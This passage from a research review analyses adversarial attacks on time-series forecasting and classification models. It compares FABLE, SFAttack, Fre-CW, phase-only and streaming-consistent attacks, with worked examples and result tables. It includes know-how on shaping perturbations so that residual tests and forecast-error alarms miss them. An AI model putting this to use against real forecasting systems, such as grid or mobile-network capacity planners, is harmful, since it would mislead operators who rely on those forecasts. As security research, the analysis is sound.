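where $x'$ is the input rebuilt from $C'$, $g$ is the forecasting model and $y'$ is the forecast that the attacker wants. The first term is the root mean squared error between the two forecasts over the whole map, so it also discourages changes away from the target. The second term penalises changes to the coefficients. The weight $\omega_f$ depends on the sub-band, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength, $10^{-6}$ in the main experiments. The Adam optimiser takes 1,000 to 2,000 steps. After each one, FABLE rebuilds the input and clips every value to within 2.5 standard deviations of the original.

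Deng and colleagues give the smallest weight to the sub-band with the most differences:

| Sub-bands | Weight | Effect on one cell at the two time steps |
|---|---|---|
| LLH, LHL | 0.8 | Same direction |
| HLL | 0.8 | Opposite directions |
| LHH | 0.5 | Same direction |
| HLH, HHL | 0.5 | Opposite directions |
| HHH | 0.2 | Opposite directions |

With a squared penalty, the best size for a change is inversely proportional to its penalty weight. If the forecast error is equally sensitive to HHH and HLL coefficients, FABLE will change an HHH coefficient four times as much as an HLL coefficient. Yet a change in HHH moves each cell up at one time step and down at the next, the pattern that most lowers the lag-1 autocorrelation of a smooth series.

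The weights treat high frequencies in space and time the same way. The LLH, LHL and LHH subbands are high-frequency only in space, and changing them can raise one cell's temperature for days while lowering its neighbour's. The theorem behind the design does not cover this mixture of spatial and temporal frequencies, and it has a counterexample even for a single series.

### The lowest sub-band

The weights don't include LLL, the overall level of each block, and Deng and colleagues are inconsistent about whether FABLE perturbs it. Their algorithm updates LLL along with the other components, but when they explain why FABLE runs faster than its rivals, they say that it doesn't perturb LLL.

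If FABLE can change LLL without a penalty, the perturbation with the lowest penalty is a slow shift of whole blocks, which is the opposite of the design's purpose. If LLL is frozen, the changes within each block must add up to zero.

The experiments suggest that the one unpenalized sub-band was frozen. When Deng and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to $10^{-3}$, the perturbation almost vanished and the attack missed its target. If that sub-band had been free, the attack could have kept perturbing it, however heavy the penalty on the other seven.

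Even then, clipping can change a block's level. Changes of +0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 add up to zero, but a limit of 0.2 reduces the first to +0.2 and makes the total −0.1. The limit in these experiments was 2.5 standard deviations, which was probably too loose for this to happen often.

### Results against ALA

ALA, which applies Adam directly to the input values, is FABLE's closest rival. Each cell in the table gives FABLE's figure first, then ALA's. The errors are totals over either the targeted part of the forecast or the rest of it, and lower is better throughout.

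| FABLE / ALA | N. American temperature | N. American rainfall | ERA5 temperature | ERA5 solar radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_T$ | 0.029 / 0.035 | 0.027 / 0.052 | 0.029 / 0.074 | 0.022 / 0.021 |
| $R_S$ | 0.062 / 0.046 | 0.019 / 0.035 | 0.0018 / 0.0019 | 0.0003 / 0.0004 |
| Average change per value | 0.014 / 0.015 | 0.045 / 0.126 | 0.009 / 0.021 | 0.0024 / 0.0050 |
| Error at the target | 0.37 / 0.36 | 69.4 / 63.0 | 3.05 / 0.63 | 3.87 / 1.52 |
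| Error elsewhere | 1.3 / 2.4 | 61 / 147 | 21.6 / 14.5 | 34.1 / 40.4 |

The comparison between FABLE and ALA is fairest on North American temperature, where the two attacks made changes of nearly equal size and hit the target about equally well. FABLE disturbed the temporal autocorrelation 18% less than ALA but the spatial autocorrelation 35% more.

On ERA5 temperature, FABLE's $R_T$ was less than half of ALA's. But its changes were also less than half the size of ALA's, and its error at the target was almost five times as large. FABLE was the weaker attack here, so it would naturally disturb the data less. On solar radiation, ALA preserved the temporal autocorrelation slightly better than FABLE, and STPGD also did better, with an $R_T$ of 0.018.

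Dividing $R_T$ by the average change gives a rough measure of damage per unit of perturbation. FABLE's ratio is 12% lower than ALA's on North American temperature and 7% lower on ERA5 temperature. On rainfall it is 42% higher, and on solar radiation more than twice as high. Most of FABLE's advantage in $R_T$ therefore seems to come from making smaller changes.

Results in an earlier version of the study are consistent with this. In that version, FABLE's changes to North American temperature were less than half the size of ALA's (0.0072 against 0.0156), and FABLE did better on both kinds of autocorrelation. When the changes were nearly equal in size, FABLE did worse than ALA on spatial autocorrelation.

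Both scores are averages over the whole map, so they favour localised attacks. If FABLE had altered only a tenth of the cells, an average $R_T$ of 0.029 would mean an average of 0.29 in those cells, and the overall average can't show whether that happened.

### Stronger penalties

Deng and colleagues varied the penalty strength on North American temperature:

| $\lambda$ | Error at the target | Average change | $R_S$ | $R_T$ | $R_T$ / average change |
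|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.0301 | 0.146 | 0.050 | 1.6 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.39 | 0.0135 | 0.064 | 0.026 | 1.9 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.46 | 0.0025 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 2.6 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.57 | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.2 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 2.05 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2.8 |

Without a penalty, FABLE preserved both kinds of autocorrelation less well than ALA and made changes twice as large, so the wavelet transform alone did not help.

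As the penalty grew, $R_T$ fell from 0.050 to 0.001, but the perturbation shrank even faster, so the ratio in the last column rose. It should have fallen if the penalty had given the perturbation a gentler shape. This isn't conclusive. $R_T$ is bounded, so large changes concentrated in a few cells would also have a low ratio.

The row for $10^{-5}$ is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the forecasting model. The changes were less than a tenth as large as without a penalty and hardly affected the autocorrelation, but the error at the target rose only from 0.38 to 0.46, and the error elsewhere fell from 1.36 to 1.17. The main experiments used a weaker penalty, so they may understate how small a successful perturbation can be.

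Comparing perturbations with equal energy, the sum of the squared changes, would separate the effect of their shape from the effect of their size. Energy determines a perturbation's variance and so its weight in the altered series' autocorrelation. The average size of the changes is a poor substitute, because changing one value in ten by 1.0 gives the same average as changing every value by 0.1 but ten times the energy.

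The test would run FABLE with the published weights, equal weights and reversed weights. The tester would adjust $\lambda$ for each version so that all three perturbations had the same energy, then compare $R_T$ and the error at the target. If favouring high frequencies protects autocorrelation, the published weights should give the lowest $R_T$ at every energy. The search that produced those weights doesn't test this, because it only covered combinations that penalised high frequencies less than low ones.

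The choice of wavelet made little difference to $R_T$. Haar belongs to the Daubechies family, whose other members use longer and smoother filters. With three of these, $R_T$ stayed between 0.025 and 0.027, but the error away from the target rose from 1.36 to as much as 1.84.

The Haar transform separates frequencies crudely because it splits the series into fixed pairs, putting their sums in the low band and their differences in the high band. The perturbation +, +, −, −, +, +, −, − falls entirely in the low band because the values in each pair are equal. Starting the same wave one step later gives +, −, −, +, +, −, −, +, which falls entirely in the high band because each pair sums to zero. Over a long series, the two perturbations have the same autocorrelation.

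### SFAttack

*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* goes further than FABLE by removing low frequencies from the perturbation altogether. Its method, SFAttack, also concentrates the changes in one short stretch of the series.

That stretch is a shapelet, a short pattern that helps tell the classes apart. To rate a candidate, the method finds its best match in every series. It then splits the dataset into series with and without a close match, and measures how well the split separates the classes. SFAttack uses the best shapelet for each class.

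The attack divides the gradient into a part inside the shapelet, $\nabla_s$, and a part outside it, $\nabla_o$, and combines them as

$$p = \frac{\nabla_s}{\lVert\nabla_s\rVert_2}+0.1\,\frac{\nabla_o}{\lVert\nabla_o\rVert_2}$$

so 99% of the energy lies inside the shapelet. A discrete cosine transform then splits $p$ into waves. SFAttack deletes the slowest ones, transforms the rest back and scales the result up to its former norm. It repeats these steps and pushes the classifier towards the class that most resembles the true one.

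On three classifiers, SFAttack succeeded about as often as earlier methods with perturbations about 17.4% smaller in norm. That amounts to 32% less energy.

For a smooth series, the filter can cancel this gain. Suppose the original perturbation is random noise with no autocorrelation. If the filter deletes the lower half of the frequencies, what remains has a lag-1 autocorrelation of $-2/\pi$, or about −0.64. Added to a series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95, the filtered perturbation lowers that autocorrelation by 67% more than noise of the same energy would. Even with 32% less energy than the original noise, it lowers it by 14% more.

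This calculation depends on total energy, so confining the changes to a shapelet does not affect it. The filter also changes values far from the shapelet, because each wave it removes runs the whole length of the series.

The study justifies using the gradient itself instead of its signs with a theorem that, for equal norms, the gradient contains less low-frequency content than FGSM's perturbation does. This isn't always true. If the gradient is 3, −1, 3, −1, its signs are 1, −1, 1, −1, which have a mean of zero, but the gradient has a mean of 1, and a constant offset is the lowest frequency.

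### Correlation and Fourier penalties

There is better evidence that high frequencies make attacks more efficient. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, tested several penalties on the 128 UCR datasets. They describe their first one as based on the normalised autocorrelation function, but for each lag $\tau$ it uses the product

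$$(x_t-\bar x)\,(x'_{t+\tau}-\bar x')$$

which compares the clean series $x$ with the altered series $x'$. It is a cross-correlation. A perturbation unrelated to the signal leaves its average value unchanged, however large or jagged the perturbation is. For example, adding a sawtooth of ±0.1 to the autoregressive series used earlier lowers the true lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.950 to 0.931, while the average product stays at 0.95.

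The penalty is a weighted sum of these products, with weights that are close to zero for lags below a midpoint $k$ and level off above it. Li and colleagues attacked InceptionTime with ten midpoints per dataset, and the attacks gradually became less successful as $k$ rose. They concluded that networks rely more on local, high-frequency information than on global, low-frequency information.

That step from lags to frequencies is unreliable because a short lag is not the same as a high frequency. The autoregressive series, for example, has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95 because low-frequency components carry most of its variance.

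Their next experiment tested the idea more directly by adding a Fourier penalty on the low-frequency part of the perturbation to SWAP, an attack designed to make the classifier's second choice its first. For comparison, they also added an ordinary penalty on the perturbation's norm. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average distance between the clean and altered series in successful attacks.

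| Network | SWAP | With norm penalty | With Fourier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 0.736 (1.060) | 0.735 (0.935) | 0.738 (0.740) |
| LSTM-FCN | 0.726 (1.150) | 0.723 (0.979) | 0.729 (0.645) |
| MACNN | 0.580 (0.831) | 0.402 (0.262) | 0.594 (0.489) |
| ResNet18 | 0.907 (0.501) | 0.906 (0.431) | 0.908 (0.323) |
| TS2V | 0.651 (1.361) | 0.441 (0.541) | 0.653 (0.855) |

The Fourier penalty shortened the distance by 30% to 44% without lowering the success rate on any network. Part of this reduction may come from penalising size. On InceptionTime, LSTM-FCN and ResNet18, the norm penalty also reduced the distance with almost no loss of success, and a stronger one might have matched the Fourier penalty. But on MACNN and TS2V, the norm penalty lowered the success rate by 18 and 21 percentage points, which suggests that restricting only the slow part has a real advantage.

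These reductions in energy are large enough to matter for autocorrelation. A sawtooth shifts the lag-1 autocorrelation of the autoregressive series about twice as far as random noise of the same energy. On InceptionTime, the Fourier penalty roughly halved the energy, so even if the penalty had turned noise into a pure sawtooth, the lag-1 shift would have been no greater than before. On the other four networks, the shift would have been smaller.

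The difference would still be visible in the increments, whose lag-1 autocorrelation is −0.10 with noise of ±0.1 and −0.19 with a sawtooth that has half the energy.

Li and colleagues also rewarded high cosine similarity between the clean and altered series, expecting this to raise the frequency of the perturbation. Cosine similarity does not depend on the order of the values, so there is no reason to expect this effect. The results were almost identical to those of plain SWAP.

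### Fre-CW

Forecasting attacks can use a Fourier penalty too. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, adapted a well-known image attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small perturbation by minimising its norm together with a measure of success. For a perturbation $r$ and a desired forecast $y'$, their version minimises a mixture of two losses:

$$L_{\text{time}}=\lVert r\rVert_2+\mathrm{MSE}\bigl(f(x+r),y'\bigr)$$

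$$L_{\text{freq}}=\bigl|F(x+r)-F(x)\bigr|+\bigl|F(f(x+r))-F(y')\bigr|$$

Here $f$ is the forecasting model, $F$ is the Fourier transform followed by normalisation, and the bars denote the sum of magnitudes over all frequencies. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the share of the frequency loss. Values between 0.5 and 0.7 usually worked best.

Feng and colleagues tested Fre-CW on six datasets and limited every change to 0.25. PatchTST, a transformer model, produced forecasts 3% to 9% closer to the target under Fre-CW than under the Carlini–Wagner attack without the frequency loss. For DLinear, a linear model, the forecasts were 1% to 6% closer. On one set of electricity-transformer data, the average distance between PatchTST's forecast and the target was 0.280 without an attack, 0.221 with PGD, 0.185 with the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.169 with Fre-CW.

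These figures measure control over the forecast rather than harm to its accuracy. The target was the true future raised by 10% of its absolute value, so a perfectly successful attack would often have made the forecast more accurate. In the untargeted tests, which are a better measure of harm, the error on a second set of transformer data rose from 0.336 to 0.534 with the Carlini–Wagner attack and to 0.552 with Fre-CW.

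The first part of the frequency loss is the one that could protect the input. Apart from the normalisation, $F(x+r)-F(x)$ is just the Fourier transform of the perturbation, so the loss favours perturbations made of few waves. It does not favour slow ones. Three perturbations of 100 values with the same energy show this:

| Perturbation with variance 0.01 | Sum of Fourier magnitudes |
|---|---|
| Sawtooth of ±0.1 | 10 |
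| One slow sine wave | 14 |
| Random signs | about 88 |

The sawtooth is the cheapest of the three, although it does the most damage to the lag-1 autocorrelation of a smooth series.

Feng and colleagues warn that adding high-frequency noise blindly can expose an attack by destroying the natural smoothness or periodicity of the data. In an example they plotted, the input produced by Fre-CW had fewer burrs than the one produced by the Carlini–Wagner attack. However, one plot is weak evidence, and they did not measure autocorrelation.

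### Changing only the phases

A different loss could compare only the strength of each wave and ignore its phase. Taken to the limit, this gives a phase-only attack, which keeps every strength $|X_k|$ and searches for angles $\theta_k$ that mislead the model:

$$x'_t=\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}|X_k|\,e^{i(\varphi_k+\theta_k)}\,e^{2\pi i k t/N}$$

where $\varphi_k$ are the original phases. This preserves the circular autocorrelation exactly and the ordinary autocorrelation approximately. The attacker has much less freedom than with FGSM or PGD. A window of 12 values has only five angles that can vary continuously.

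Shifting a wave's phase by a small angle is equivalent to adding a second wave of the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle out of step, whose amplitude is the original amplitude times the angle in radians. If all the angles are about the same size, the perturbation has a spectrum of about the same shape as the signal's, so it is about as smooth or rough as the signal.

In the series 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2, one slow wave carries 99.5% of the variance. Shifting the phase of this wave by 0.2 radians (11 degrees) moves the peak by a quarter of a time step, changes no value by more than 0.43, and raises the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.50 to 0.51. The table shows what the attacker gives up by comparing the resulting rise in the forecast with the rise from FGSM, for the two toy models used earlier.

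| Model | Turning the slow wave | FGSM with a limit of 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last three values | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Parabola through the last three values | 0.37 | 3.0 |

The phase change is nearly as effective as FGSM against the averaging model, but it has about an eighth of FGSM's effect against the parabola model, which reacts strongly to differences between neighbouring values. Changing the phase of the one remaining wave as well could add at most another 0.18.

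For smooth data, a phase-only attack mainly changes the timing of events. In hourly temperatures, shifting the phase of the daily cycle by 6 degrees moves the afternoon peak by 24 minutes. That could be natural variation in the weather, but in data with a fixed schedule, such as a shop's opening hours, even a small shift could be impossible.

### High frequencies or smoothness?

SFAttack and FABLE favour high-frequency perturbations, whereas SGM and the Gaussian kernels used on heart recordings favour low-frequency ones. Papers taking each approach claim that their perturbations are harder to notice.

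Papers differ on what pattern gradient-sign attacks such as FGSM add to a series. Pialla and colleagues designed SGM to remove a sawtooth pattern. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* instead criticizes FGSM for adding square waves, which abruptly shift the level of the series. These descriptions can both be right, because the pattern depends on the model's gradient.

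Researchers disagree mainly about what an observer would notice, and less about what fools a network. Pialla and colleagues suggested that sawteeth and spikes help an attack, and Li and colleagues' Fourier penalty achieved the same success with smaller perturbations by favouring high frequencies.

For autocorrelation, neither camp is right in general, because the answer depends on the signal. Let $s_x(\omega)$ and $s_\delta(\omega)$ be the shares of the signal's and the perturbation's variance at frequency $\omega$, and let $w$ be the perturbation's share of the total variance. If the two are unrelated, the mixing formula becomes

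$$\rho_{x+\delta}(l)-\rho_x(l)=w\int_0^{\pi}\bigl(s_\delta(\omega)-s_x(\omega)\bigr)\cos(\omega l)\,d\omega$$

so the autocorrelation stays the same at every lag if the two spectra have the same shape. The table gives the shift at lag 1 for signals of variance 1 and perturbations of ±0.1.

| Lag-1 autocorrelation of the signal | Sawtooth | Random signs | Slow (lag-1 autocorrelation 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
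| 0.95 (slowly varying temperature) | −0.019 | −0.009 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | −0.015 | −0.005 | +0.004 |
| 0 (white noise) | −0.010 | 0.000 | +0.009 |
| −0.5 (increments of white noise) | −0.005 | +0.005 | +0.014 |

At equal energy, the slow perturbation preserves autocorrelation best for the two smoother signals, and random signs preserve it best for white noise. The sawtooth does as well as random signs only when the signal tends to alternate. Smooth perturbations are therefore a good choice for temperatures and most heart recordings, but a poor one for financial returns, which are close to white noise.

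The order can reverse when the perturbations differ in energy. For the signal with autocorrelation 0.95, a sawtooth does less damage at lag 1 than random signs if it has less than 49% of their energy, or changes less than 70% as large. The Fourier penalty of Li and colleagues achieved reductions of about this size or more. If the other perturbation is slow, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, the sawtooth does less damage only if it has less than about one thirty-ninth of the slow perturbation's energy, or changes less than about one sixth as large.

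FABLE's weights can be judged in the same way. In the autoregressive series, the sums in the Haar transform contain 97.5% of the energy and the differences contain 2.5%. A perturbation with its energy split in the same proportions would nearly preserve the autocorrelation. If the forecast is equally sensitive to both, the energy of a change is inversely proportional to the square of its weight, so this split would require a penalty about six times as heavy on differences as on sums. FABLE penalises differences less. Its scores can still be low because its perturbations have so little energy.

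A penalty that follows the signal's own spectrum would avoid having to choose between the camps. It would divide the squared change at each frequency by the signal's usual power there. For the autoregressive series, this is approximately proportional to

$$\sum_t\bigl(\delta_t-0.95\,\delta_{t-1}\bigr)^2$$

This penalty is 0.038 per step for a sawtooth of ±0.1, 0.019 for random signs of the same size, and 0.001 for a perturbation of that size that changes sign about once in 40 steps. For white noise, the penalty becomes $\sum_t\delta_t^2$, which is the same for all three. The expression in brackets is also what the perturbation adds to the residuals of a correctly fitted model, so an attack that keeps this penalty low is also hard for a residual test to detect.

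## Simulations of live data streams: one history that cannot be rewritten

Penalties on smoothness or frequency apply to one window at a time, but neighbouring windows in a live stream share most of their measurements. With windows of 96 steps, an attack that perturbs each window separately can change the same measurement in up to 96 different ways, although the sensor reports it only once.

### Three windows, three versions of one value

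Suppose a model reads three values and extends the straight line through the last two, so its forecast is $2x_n - x_{n-1}$. In the series 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3, 2, the first three windows give forecasts of 7, 7 and 6, each too high by 1. FGSM with $\epsilon=0.5$ raises the last value of each window, lowers the middle one, and leaves the first unchanged because its weight is zero.

| Clean window | Altered window | Altered forecast | True next value |
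|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 2, 2.5, 5.5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 3, 4.5, 6.5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 5, 6, 6 | 5, 5.5, 6.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

The third measurement in the series, originally 5, is now 5.5 in the first window, 4.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 6.25, but no single record could contain all three windows. If each measurement must have the same value in every window, the most damaging perturbation within the same limit raises the error to 4.25.

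### The shared-timestamp constraint

Su and colleagues rule out such conflicts. If step $l$ of window $n$ and step $j$ of window $i$ are the same moment $t$, their constraint requires

$$\delta_{n,l}=\delta_{i,j}=p_t, \qquad |p_t|\le\epsilon\,|v_t|$$

where $v_t$ is the measured value. With $\epsilon=0.1$, as in their main experiments, each value can move by up to 10% of its own size. The constraint removes most of the attacker's freedom. For 1,000 consecutive windows of 96 steps, separate attacks set 96,000 perturbation values, and a consistent attack sets 1,095.

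Their method computes the gradient in every window of the altered series and adds up the entries that belong to the same moment:

$$g_t=\sum_{i\,:\,t\in\text{window }i}\nabla_{v_t}L\bigl(f(x'_i),y_i\bigr)$$

The attack then moves the value at $t$ up or down according to the sign of a running total of these sums from the current and earlier steps (momentum). It repeats this ten times. Each repetition needs one pass through the model per window, so the attack takes about as much computation as PGD. The printed update multiplies the sign by $v_t$, which would reverse the step for negative values, so Su and colleagues presumably mean the magnitude of $v_t$.

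In the three-window example, the first window pulls the third measurement up with strength 2, the second pulls it down with strength 1, and the third doesn't respond to it. The sum is positive, so the method raises the measurement. It ends with −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and +0.5 for the second to fifth values and a mean squared error of 3.58. It doesn't reach the maximum of 4.25 because small steps from the clean series lead to a different peak.

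### Results on three datasets

Su and colleagues attacked four forecasting models using hourly data on electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic. The models were FreTS (feed-forward), SegRNN (recurrent), TimesNet (convolutional) and iTransformer (a transformer network). Each model read 96 values and forecast the next 96. The table gives the average rise in mean squared error when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

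| Attack | Electricity transformers | Consumption | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.1% | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| PGD | 4.6% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 6.4% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| Temporal-characteristics attack (cosine clipping) | 5.5% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| Summed gradients with momentum | 10.9% | 25.7% | 9.5% |

The high average for consumption comes partly from iTransformer, whose error rose by 55.6%. The errors of the other three models rose by 15% to 24%.

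The comparison is unfair to the older attacks. Su and colleagues computed each one's perturbations window by window, then picked one of the conflicting values at random for each moment. On average, only one of the 96 values in a window comes from the perturbation designed for that window. A better adaptation of FGSM would sum the gradients first and take a single step. The new method does roughly this when run for only one step, and in a test on SegRNN, one step already brought it close to its best result. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from summing the gradients rather than from momentum or repeated steps.

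Su and colleagues also ran the older attacks on TimesNet with the traffic data, allowing overlapping windows to have different values for the same moment. FGSM raised the error by 86% and PGD by 60%, compared with 15.5% for summed gradients. With one randomly chosen value per moment, FGSM raised it by only 3.8%. A robustness test that ignores the overlap between windows can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger to a live system. The size of the exaggeration is uncertain, because this was one model on one dataset and a better attack with consistent values might raise the error by more than 15.5%.

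The extra damage from conflicting values didn't carry over to other models. When Su and colleagues applied the TimesNet perturbations to the other three models, FGSM raised their average error by 0.2%, PGD lowered it by 0.3%, and summed gradients raised it by 0.9%. In their plots, perturbations from summed gradients followed similar paths across models, while those from the momentum attack differed widely.

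### A guarantee that ignores consistency

Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, proved a limit on the damage from both kinds of attack. Their model adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every item in the stream before making a prediction. If $\epsilon$ is the average size of the perturbations and a window contains $w$ items, the model's average performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, can fall by at most

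$$w\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the Gauss error function. With perturbations a tenth as large as the noise, the limit is 8 percentage points for windows of two items and 40 points for windows of ten. Beyond about 25 items it exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing.

The limit is the same whether the attacker alters each item once or differently in every window. The proof replaces clean items with altered ones one at a time and adds up the largest effect each replacement could have, so requiring an item's copies to match across windows does not lower the limit. The limit is only an upper bound, and the TimesNet results suggest that the actual damage differs a lot between the two cases. It also rises with window length, whereas Su and colleagues found that attacks on SegRNN became less effective as its windows grew from 48 to 120 steps.

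### A fixed past and an unknown future

Consistent perturbations can still require knowledge of the future. In the experiments of Su and colleagues, the perturbation at each moment depends on every window that contains that moment, and the last window's forecast extends 191 steps beyond it. The attack uses the true values for all those steps, so it measures vulnerability in hindsight and nobody could run it on a live stream.

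Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, set out the stricter problem. An attacker can observe only values that have already arrived and can alter only values that have not:

$$r_t=g(x_1,\dots,x_{t-d-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the perturbation at time $t$, $g$ is the rule that generates it, and $d$ is the delay for computing and applying it. The attacker has seen none of the recording at the start and sees more as it plays, but has less of it left to change, until nothing can be changed at the end.

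Gong and colleagues point out that dependence between data points makes the problem solvable, because past values carry information about future ones. High autocorrelation therefore helps the attacker. In the autoregressive series with coefficient 0.95, the current value explains 90% of the variance of the next value and 29% of the variance of the value 12 steps ahead.

In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil measured what an attacker can achieve under these restrictions. The target was a neural network that reads the last six traffic measurements from a mobile-network cell and forecasts how much capacity the operator should reserve. The simulated attacker could see the traffic and query the model, but had no access to its internals. At each step, the attacker could raise or lower the newest measurement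 by a fixed amount, or leave it alone. Earlier measurements kept any changes already made to them.

The loss reflects an operator's costs. It is about 1 whenever the reserved capacity falls short of demand, which breaks the operator's service agreement. When capacity exceeds demand, the loss is the excess beyond a small margin. The table covers data from Milan and from a challenge run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and shows the effect of changes equal to 10% of peak traffic.

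| | Milan, clean | Milan, attacked | ITU, clean | ITU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Forecasts below demand | 2.9% | 10.5% | 2.3% | 4.4% |

The attack moved the forecasts by similar amounts on both datasets, 21% on average for Milan and 17% for ITU. The damage was greater for Milan because many of its clean forecasts were only just above demand, so a small decrease was enough to cause a shortage. Similar sensitivity to perturbations can therefore lead to different amounts of harm, depending on the safety margin.

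Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's knowledge of the future by adding random noise to the true next value, with a mean squared error of 0.025 for the results above. Perfect knowledge would have raised the Milan loss to about 3.1 times its clean level, rather than 2.4 times. A real forecaster can be wrong in the same direction for hours, which unbiased noise doesn't reproduce. Miermont and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound for a given accuracy.

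The damage continued after the attack stopped, because altered measurements stayed in the input for six forecasts. It was greatest in the first of these and faded as clean values replaced the altered ones. A window of six values is very short, so each altered value makes up a sixth of the input. Miermont and colleagues leave longer windows and forecasts further ahead to future work.

### Attacking fewer than one step in ten

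*INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker to a buffer of recent data and to fewer than 10% of the time steps. Unlike Miermont and colleagues, Tokgoz and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model, a convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one minute ahead. They report errors up to 2.17 times as large as those from a non-selective attack on one dataset, and up to 2.42 times as large on Pecan Street, a dataset covering 25 homes in Texas.

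Those ratios compare one attack with another, so they don't show how much either attack raised the error above its clean level. INTARG's choice of when to attack also inflates its score. The model gives a range for each forecast, and INTARG attacks when that range is unusually wide. Tokgoz and colleagues describe these as moments of high confidence, but a wide range normally means low confidence. They calculate the error only at the attacked steps, where the model would probably have made large errors without an attack.

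The way the error grows with the perturbation limit supports this explanation. These are the root mean squared errors for Pecan Street when both strategies used BIM:

| Perturbation limit | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTARG | 0.241 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
| Non-selective attack | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.177 |

A straight line through the two rows, extended back to a limit of zero, gives an error of about 0.22 for INTARG and 0.06 for its rival. The relationship may not be linear, but most of the gap would apparently exist without any attack. Checking this requires the clean error at the steps INTARG selected, which Tokgoz and colleagues do not report.

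It is also unclear whether INTARG keeps past values fixed. Tokgoz and colleagues perturb the input at selected steps and leave it clean at the others, but they don't say whether a perturbed value stays perturbed in later windows. If it reverts to its clean value, the attack rewrites history as the window-by-window attacks do.

### Consistent perturbations can still be jagged

Consistency across windows and preserved autocorrelation are independent properties. In the three-window example, the most damaging consistent perturbation is a sawtooth that changes the second to fifth values by −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Likewise, an attacker who adds a sawtooth of ±0.1 to the long autoregressive stream once, before the model divides it into windows, satisfies the shared-timestamp constraint. The sawtooth still lowers the lag-1 autocorrelation of the series slightly and that of the increments sharply,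 as in the earlier worked example.

An attack can also preserve the autocorrelation within each window but produce an inconsistent history. Suppose it adds 0.1 to every value in one window and subtracts 0.1 from every value in the next, overlapping window. Each window's autocorrelation stays exactly the same, but every measurement the windows share now has two values that are 0.2 apart.

Su and colleagues, Miermont and colleagues, and Tokgoz and colleagues did not measure autocorrelation. Su and colleagues do describe their perturbations as more regular and smoother than those of other attacks, on the basis of plots. Summing gradients could have this effect, but it depends on the model and its errors. For a linear model that forecasts one step ahead, let $w_k$ be the weight on the value $k$ steps before the forecast, and $e_s$ the error in the forecast for moment $s$. With squared error as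 the loss, the summed gradient is

$$g_t=2\sum_k w_k\,e_{t+k}$$

which is a weighted sum of the next few forecast errors. If those errors are white noise, a model that averages the last three values produces a smooth gradient with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.67. The straight-line model, with weights 2 and −1, produces a jagged one with −0.4. In the experiments of Su and colleagues, each window had 96 forecast targets and shared 95 of them with the next window. The errors therefore probably changed slowly from window to window, which would favour smooth perturbations.

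How the 10% limit is applied can also affect autocorrelation. If every value in the series is positive and the perturbation never changes sign, the altered series can be the original scaled up by 10%, with the same autocorrelation at every lag. If the sign flips at every step, the loss of autocorrelation depends on the average level of the data. Lag-1 autocorrelation falls from 0.95 to 0.93 for a series with mean zero, but to 0.55 for a series whose mean is five times its standard deviation. Su and colleagues do not specify whether they applied the limit to the raw measurements or to standardised ones.

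In the mobile-network study, Miermont and colleagues ran, for comparison, an attack that raised or lowered each new measurement at random. This perturbation is consistent, since it never rewrites the past or uses the future, but it isn't smooth, because its signs have no autocorrelation. Suppose a cell's traffic has a standard deviation of 0.2 on their scale, where peak traffic is about 1, and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95. Random changes of ±0.1 would lower the autocorrelation to 0.76.

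Attacking only a few steps preserves autocorrelation better. If an attacker changes a random tenth of the values in the autoregressive series by ±0.1, the lag-1 autocorrelation of the series falls only from 0.950 to 0.949, and that of its increments falls only from −0.025 to −0.034.

An alarm that goes off when incoming values differ too much from the model's forecasts can also discourage jagged perturbations. One of the detectors in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) is an alarm of this kind. The paper defines an attack as one signal added to the whole stream, which makes the attack consistent by definition. It replaces the norm bound with a rule that the attack must not trigger more alarms than clean data would.

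With a correct one-step forecast of the autoregressive series, a sawtooth of ±0.1 raises the typical forecast error from 0.31 to 0.37, while a slow perturbation of the same size leaves it at 0.31. This alarm would therefore push an attacker towards slow changes, which the shared-timestamp constraint alone does not do. But the experiments do not test the alarm and the constraint together. Anand and Pappas computed a separate attack for each window and evaluated the model at 50 points spread across a year, too far apart for their 84-hour windows to overlap.

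## Simulations of physical systems: vehicle motion and weather

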